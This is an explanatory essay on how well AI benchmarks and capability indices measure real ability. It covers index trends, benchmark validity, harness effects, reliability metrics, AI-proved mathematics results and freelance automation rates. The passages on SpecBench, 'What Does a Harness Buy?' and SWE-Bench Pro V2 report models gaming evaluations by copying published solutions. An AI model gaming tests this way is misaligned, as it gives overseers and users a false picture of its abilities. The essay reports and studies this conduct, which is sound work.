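In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier. The trend for non-reasoning models was six points a year. Extending the faster trend to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval.

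Small score differences between models mean little. Fable 5's 90% interval ran from 159 to 166, which included the previous record holder's score. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents this as a better-justified way to estimate such uncertainty.

The cause of the faster growth is less certain than its size. Ho's group found a similar acceleration, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but dated it to the spring of 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later repeated the search with four ways of selecting and preparing the data, and its main conclusions held in all four.

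In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's improved at their old pace until late 2025 and then roughly twice as fast. On this account, each company's progress sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a single change in training raised scores on many benchmarks. That could mean that practice at reasoning helps with all kinds of tasks, or that companies began training their models on many skills at the same time.

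How much improvement a point represents also depends on the formula. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain on the index to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modeling assumptions determine the size of each step, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The essay also says the index measures a propensity to score well across benchmarks, which may not be the same as capability.

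### One large component and a smaller one

The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model. Principal component analysis is one way to check this. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each sum is called a component. If benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no component would account for much more variation than the others.

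Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied this method to the scores behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and the largest were fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. A model with a high value on this component is better at nearly everything the benchmarks test.

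The second component was only slightly larger than random data would be expected to produce. It had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The pattern matches what Ho's group found in the errors of the index, where Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

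The analysis probably makes models look somewhat more one-dimensional than they are. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the results of the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar results on some tests will have similar results on others, which is part of what Epoch AI was trying to find out.

Other studies have found different numbers of components. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), with a study by Ilić from the same year, which found one. Such results depend on the choice of tests, since no analysis can find an ability that none of the tests measures. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests that covers most human abilities, and AI may need a different set.

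*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Over such a long period, some of the correlation must come from progress over time. Krakauer points out that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model could be good at hundreds of tasks because its developer trained it on each one separately.

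### When developers prepare for everything

That possibility is the main objection to treating a shared gain as evidence of wider ability. Epoch AI's essay describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

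In the contingent world, a company with more money for data and compute would do better on every test. The first component would then largely reflect how much each company had invested, and the second how it had divided the investment. Similarly, in the worked example, if a developer prepared for all three benchmarks and raised its scores to 98%, 75% and 13%, the index would give a capability of 1.55, the same as for a model that had become more able in general.

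There are past examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, beat specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics too.

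Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their set of tests probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would double its weight in the index. A developer who prepared a model for math and reasoning tests would therefore raise many of the scores at once. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimize for benchmarks and cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are.

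Some evidence favors a real common ability. In the train-before-test experiments, which used models with at most 14 billion parameters, agreement between benchmarks increased after every model was given the same practice. It should have decreased if benchmarks had agreed mainly because some developers prepared for all of them and others didn't. Capability estimates are also similar whether they come from benchmarks that leading developers report or from ones they don't, but this is weaker evidence because general test practice would raise scores on both.

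Epoch AI proposes the more direct test of finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the first component. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data they can't see. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the sample. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments, comes fairly close to the proposed test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it and also held the record on the index at the time, as one would expect in the deep world. But one well-known benchmark isn't enough to settle the question, because developers had reason to prepare for that kind of test too.

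### A check from training loss

Loss partly avoids the objection, because practice on a test format barely affects loss on ordinary text or code. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

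Preparation for benchmarks doesn't explain that recent change well, because the base models have become much better at predicting code that wasn't in their training data. But this measure covers only one company's code, and newer models may have trained on more code like it, so it isn't evidence that the models improved equally at everything.

The earlier years are harder to interpret. The index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's models were setting most of the records, but OpenAI's pretraining loss kept falling at its old, slow pace until 2026, so most of the extra progress in that period probably came after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning improved one general ability or many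 separate ones.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

The same uncertainty affects estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate it with

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is a model's training compute, *k* is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and *b* is everything else that makes a model better. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

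The estimates are very uncertain. The central estimates for the three Llama generations are 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

*b* covers everything except compute, so it includes better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts filtering training data as software progress, along with changes to model design. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter's list of recent training improvements includes both data rephrased by a language model and a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters). Rephrasing that lets a model learn more from the same compute would count as algorithmic progress, and many people would agree that it should.

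Test preparation also raises *b*, though, and a fairly small amount would change the estimate a lot. On the middle benchmark in the worked example, an increase of 0.1 in *C* raises the score from 50% to 55%. If preparation added that much to measured capability every year, the true rise in *b* would be 0.197 instead of 0.297, and the annual factor would be 3.2 instead of 6. An effect of this size is plausible, since giving older and newer models equal practice removed most of a seven-point lead that the newer models had on MMLU at equal compute.

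The compute used to make synthetic data is another complication. Ho's group left out models known to have learned from a stronger one, because *F* covers only the final training run and not the teacher's compute. They mention that large-scale generation of synthetic data can also use compute that *F* doesn't count. If a developer uses a lot of compute to generate training text and then little to train a model on it, the lower *F* looks like the result of a better algorithm, although some of the compute has only moved to an earlier step.

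Other estimates vary with what they count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of between about three and four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and it includes improvements made after pretraining. Its capability scores come from Artificial Analysis, so preparation for benchmarks could inflate this estimate too.

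Kaplan, who has information that outsiders lack, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ho's figures also support the claim about algorithmic progress, but less strongly, since the annual rise of 0.297 in *b* is a little over half of the 0.55 that the best models gained each year.

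Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Ho's rate would not change if they were too high by the same factor every year. But if that factor has grown, *b* has risen faster than outsiders calculated, and the true rate is higher than Ho's.

His statement is good evidence that more compute doesn't account for most of Anthropic's recent gains. Better data could account for much of them, but his statement doesn't show how much of the progress came from data, how much of that data a model wrote, or how much of the measured gain would remain on tests nobody had prepared for. To isolate the effect of the data, Anthropic could train two models with the same method and the same compute, one on its data from 2024 and one on its data from 2026, and compare their losses on text that resembles neither set.

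## What benchmark tasks and graders leave out

Even when a model has never seen a test's questions, its score can overstate how well it does the work, because the test covers only part of that work. A benchmark has what researchers call construct validity to the degree that its score is good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, which has long tried to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as personality.

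### What a SWE-bench score measures

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines the 500 tasks in a benchmark that many people read as a test of software engineering. All the tasks come from 12 popular Python projects, and nearly half come from one, Django. The benchmark's creators used only changes that a project's maintainers had accepted and that included changes to the project's tests. Human reviewers then removed more than two thirds of the candidates.

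Both steps favor small, self-contained bugs. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% ask for a new feature and 4% ask for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. The official fixes for the under-15-minute tasks change five lines on average. The estimates may be optimistic, since engineers who tried four of those tasks for METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

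The only instructions are the text of the issue. In one task from SymPy, an algebra package, that text suggests a solution close to the one the maintainers adopted. The grader checks that the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and that the tests that passed before still do. Nobody reads the code, so a repair that adds a new fault gets full credit if no test checks for it.

The benchmark leaves out much of a programmer's job. The model doesn't have to decide what to build, interpret vague requests, design a system or revise its work after a colleague's review. It also never works in private code, where most programmers spend their time. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized faults in Python projects on its own. Such a score would be much weaker evidence of ability in software engineering as a whole.

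### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well other benchmarks handle this problem. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a keyword search, an automatic screen and a manual check to narrow these to the ones that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445 papers.

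| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Score at least some answers by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark has construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned a disputed concept, such as harmlessness. A test's questions can also limit what it measures in ways its name doesn't suggest. Students take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A perfect AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

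These counts are rough. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. And a paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, so the 53.4% measures reporting more than quality. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math, and object only when people treat its results as evidence about logical reasoning as a whole.

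### Work that is easy to grade

Exact-match scoring needs a right answer known in advance, which most jobs don't produce. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with 1,016 American occupations. A language model assigned benchmark tasks to the US government's categories of work, and its choices matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample.

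The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that people work in mostly by computer hardly appeared:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favor work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, since nothing like a unit test exists for a legal brief or a promotion decision. But GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, touches almost half of the job families with only 220 items. Programming is also useful in many other jobs, so progress in it may be worth more than its share of employment suggests.

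The imbalance matters more because reinforcement learning also depends on graders, so the work that is easiest to test is also easiest to train on. If models were improving much more slowly at management or law, few of these benchmarks would show it.

### Passing tests and finishing the job

Even in programming, a model can pass the tests without doing the job well. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing tests can overstate a program's quality. Coding agents were given 30 programs to write, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent sees a full description of the program and tests that each check one feature. A second, hidden set of tests checks those features in combination.

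In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may combine all three in one query. One agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code handled each feature separately, so the grouping step couldn't find columns that the joining step had added.

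All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the shortfall on the hidden tests grew with program size. According to the paper's abstract, it grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The figure is about 27 in the body of the paper, where it is identified as the trend for the 90th percentile, so it describes runs with unusually large gaps. The average gap also grew, but it was only loosely related to code size (*R*² of 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines.

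Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures involved features that didn't work together or unusual cases that the program didn't handle. Combining features is also harder than implementing them one at a time, so a programmer who had never seen the visible tests might leave a gap too. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the problem were lack of skill. Adding combined tests to the visible set helped only sometimes. The gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a compiler rose by 25.

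Exploitation has been much more common in some other settings. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) threw out their early runs because models had taken a published solution in 71% of trials. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that had copied solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the researchers blocked the source, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would add almost 16 percentage points to a score on the 731-task benchmark.

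### What maintainers would accept

A human reviewer can catch problems that tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written repairs and decided whether they would add each one to the project. They didn't know which repairs a model had written. The AI-written repairs came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

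Maintainers are strict and not always consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, which their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR counts that rate as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its repairs.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the reported fault and some broke other code, but others worked and were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

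METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the repair. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Reviewers may have recognized some of the human repairs, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the models. The result is good evidence that a test score of 60% doesn't mean a project could use 60% of the repairs as they stand.

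### Success on repeated attempts

Most benchmark scores are averages, often from a single attempt at each task. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each, and both succeed in 60% of attempts. The first solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four, while the second solves each task in three of five attempts. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't rely on the second for any of them.

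Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed. Each task contributes 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if it is success half the time. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. An agent that always fails would also score 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy.

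In one study, researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and a customer service simulation. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to small changes, and the ability to predict failure, improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, but they were not much more consistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The study used one harness per benchmark and only 26 customer service tasks, so other setups might give different results.

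This problem shrinks as scores approach 100%. If average accuracy is *a*, then *C* can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy but 0.81 at 95%. A model that nearly saturates a benchmark therefore has to be fairly consistent, at least on tasks like those in the test. The remaining failures matter less if someone catches them. An assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still be useful to someone who checks its work, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable in a system that issues refunds by itself.

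### One model in several harnesses

A score also depends on the harness, sometimes heavily. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks from a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which requires an agent to rerun a published paper's code and report a result.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent | 51.3% |
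| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCode | 82.1% |

The software around GPT-5.4, called a harness, lowered its score by 44 points. The researchers looked for the cause in the logs and found that GPT-5.4 tried to read a value off a picture of a chart in 56% of runs with the CORE-Agent harness, compared with 1% with Codex. Such readings were usually right when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when an agent fell back on them after abandoning the code. Anyone who tested only with CORE-Agent would also have thought Claude far better at this work.

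Differences this large are unusual between well-built harnesses. Liu and Han ran seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated many runs unchanged, which earlier comparisons had rarely done. In a typical comparison on 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, the results ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of the 12 comparisons between harnesses. But OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. Cost varied more than accuracy, by a factor of three to four for one model.

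*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with the same model and harness, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a 9.5-point difference that is harder to dismiss as noise.

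Tight limits on memory or computing resources make the setup matter more. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time and changed how the harness shortened old material and responded to stalled work. The model then completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

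### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine, accepts many of the complaints against them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' online summary of his book lists several, including narrow research goals, gaming and results that don't carry over to the real world. It also cites Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it.

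In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt defends benchmarks as a way to rank models. He argues that a model's accuracy on one dataset seldom carries over to another, even a similar one, but the order of models often does. His main example is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which a neural network's win in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. Researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the most important model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

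The ImageNot result doesn't transfer directly to today's language models. In that experiment, every design trained on the same new data, so none was better prepared than another. Commercial models have had different preparation, and their rankings often conflict between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues brought the rankings of small open models into much closer agreement by giving every model the same practice before testing. This supports Hardt's view, but also shows that it depends on models being equally prepared.

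Agent rankings also depend on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how well rankings agree across harnesses on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, the version that Nadgir's team corrected, but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a wide interval of 0.00 to 0.58. Even when overall agreement is high, the harness can make a large difference for one model, as it did for GPT-5.4.

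Another defense, which doesn't rely on rankings, is to repair faulty benchmarks, and strong models can help find the faults. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. To check a rewritten instruction, they had an engineer who hadn't seen the original solve the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. The researchers note that small differences among the top models no longer reflect ability, but that the test still separates weaker models. Scores on the 51 hardest tasks ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. Models may still have memorized the projects' public solutions, which are older than the models, and the repairs can't fix that.

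High scores can also carry over to new material of the same kind. Nadgir and colleagues wrote a second set of 19 CORE-Bench tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, fields the original set hadn't covered. Twelve versions of the Codex agent scored between 84% and 100% on them. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few tasks, but the agents had clearly learned more than how to rerun papers from the original fields.

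### Constant and growing errors

Benchmark scores can be far too high and still show accurately how fast models are improving, as long as *ξ*, the systematic gap between score and ability, stays the same. If *ξ* grows as training becomes more like the test, progress looks faster than it is.

The invented figures below show three ways in which test scores and maintainers' decisions could develop over two years.

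| Invented example | Repairs that pass the tests | Repairs that maintainers accept | Accepted share of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays at 24 points | 44% → 64% | 20% → 40% | 45% → 63% |
| Maintainers always reject half of the passing repairs | 40% → 80% | 20% → 40% | 50% → 50% |
| Training moves toward the tests | 40% → 80% | 20% → 28% | 50% → 35% |

If the gap between the test score and the share of usable repairs stays constant, both rise by the same number of points. If maintainers always reject half of the repairs that pass, a rise in the test score from 40% to 80% raises the usable share from 20% to 40%. The gap then widens from 20 to 40 points, even though passing the tests is as good a sign of quality as before. A pass becomes a worse sign that a repair is usable only if maintainers reject a larger share of passing repairs than before.

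METR checked whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance was widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so a constant gap can't be ruled out. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could have been widening or narrowing quickly. The trend also varied by project. The gap widened for Sphinx, a documentation tool, and appeared to narrow for scikit-learn, a machine learning library. METR considers this only weak evidence of slower progress. A steady rejection rate could produce even a clearly widening gap, as in the second row of the table.

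Some errors will probably grow. Bean and colleagues point out that many researchers competing on one benchmark keep the methods that suit it, so overfitting can build up even if everyone acts in good faith. Nadgir and colleagues describe a similar process in agent development, where developers adjust prompts, tools and time limits after seeing which tasks fail. Faulty tests such as those in SWE-bench Verified can add to the growth because they lower the scores of models that haven't seen the official fixes.

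In SpecBench, the hidden-test gap was larger for bigger programs but smaller for stronger models. As benchmarks move to longer tasks and models improve, the first effect widens the gap and the second narrows it. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

Hardt's defense of rankings doesn't settle whether the trend in scores is accurate. If all developers train toward a test to the same degree, their models can stay in the right order while every score becomes more inflated.

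## Results in real work and research

AI systems settled many open questions in mathematics in 2026. A developer can prepare a model for this kind of question but can't train it on an answer that nobody has found, so a model that settles one hasn't simply recalled the solution.

### Two open problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing has about two such pairs per point, because each interior point has four neighbors at distance one and each pair involves two points. Shrinking the grid so that five steps make one unit raises this to about six pairs per point. Each interior point is then one unit from 12 others, four of them five steps away along its row or column and eight of them three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². The number of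 pairs per point keeps growing with larger grids and better-chosen scales, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any *ε* above zero, he expected the total number of pairs to stay below *n*^(1+*ε*) once *n* is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. For some fixed *ε* > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, cites the result as proof that AI can contribute to research mathematics autonomously.

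The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. For one million it gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on this error for every *x* from 2,657 upward:

|*P*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

where *P*(*x*) is the true count. At one million the limit is about 550 and the error is 130. Computers can confirm the limit for one number after another, but only a proof covers all of them.

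On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. People contributed more to this proof than to the unit distance result. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

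### Thirty-two of the top hundred

Two famous results could be exceptions. To see how common such results are, the blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The ranking is a better sample than a company's announcements, since no AI company chose the problems.

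On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyzed them a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. About 63% were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases.

Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many candidates. djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Each result took OpenAI only the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

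So the rise in mathematics scores can't consist only of recalled answers, because here the training data had no answers to reproduce. A model could still recall methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing a manifold (a curved space) with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that developed it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Mathematicians also apply known methods to problems where nobody has tried them, so this kind of recall is part of mathematical ability.

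### What the proofs leave open

OpenAI's model produced those 372 results from about 4,000 problems. About 234 were full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. By then OpenAI's models had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a test that once looked close to research, but they still couldn't solve most real research problems.

A 6% success rate is very useful in mathematics because failed attempts do little harm and are easier to identify than in most jobs. A computer can check a formal proof, and 42% of the October results came with a complete one in Lean. Mathematicians had to read the others to find any faults, and by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

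The same property makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, so the results could reflect a large gain in one kind of reasoning and much smaller gains elsewhere. They also came from internal models, so they don't show how much of a public model's score on any given benchmark is inflated.

A proved theorem may also have no immediate practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, as they have from earlier mathematics.

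### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI research is a useful comparison because its results are measurable but slower to check. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, so it needed less than half as much for the same progress. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

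Agents have done less well at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents for a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents achieved at most 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

The two tests differ in how much of the project they leave to the model. *TasteVal* supplies the task and a working programmer, while Owen and Bye's test requires the model to come up with an idea good enough to rival a published one. Their early results cover only one technique, and another might have been easier to match. Still, the low score suggests that a clear measure of success isn't enough when trying an idea takes a whole training run. A model can test thousands of steps in a proof with the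 same resources.

### Freelance projects

The most demanding broad test of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs. It contains 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic images of it in two colors of gold. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with those of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

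The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates as of July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate when the index came out in late 2025 was 2.5%, so it rose sixfold in less than a year. Some of that rise came from the harness, which gave the newer models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is fairer because both had this setup. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project instead of $50, but its tokens also cost more.

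The models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match people's decisions on four earlier agents, which had completed 3.3% of projects between them. The judge scored newer models far too high, with GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. Its scores implied a rise of about 16 points from the earlier agents to Opus 4.8, when the real rise was five. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly.

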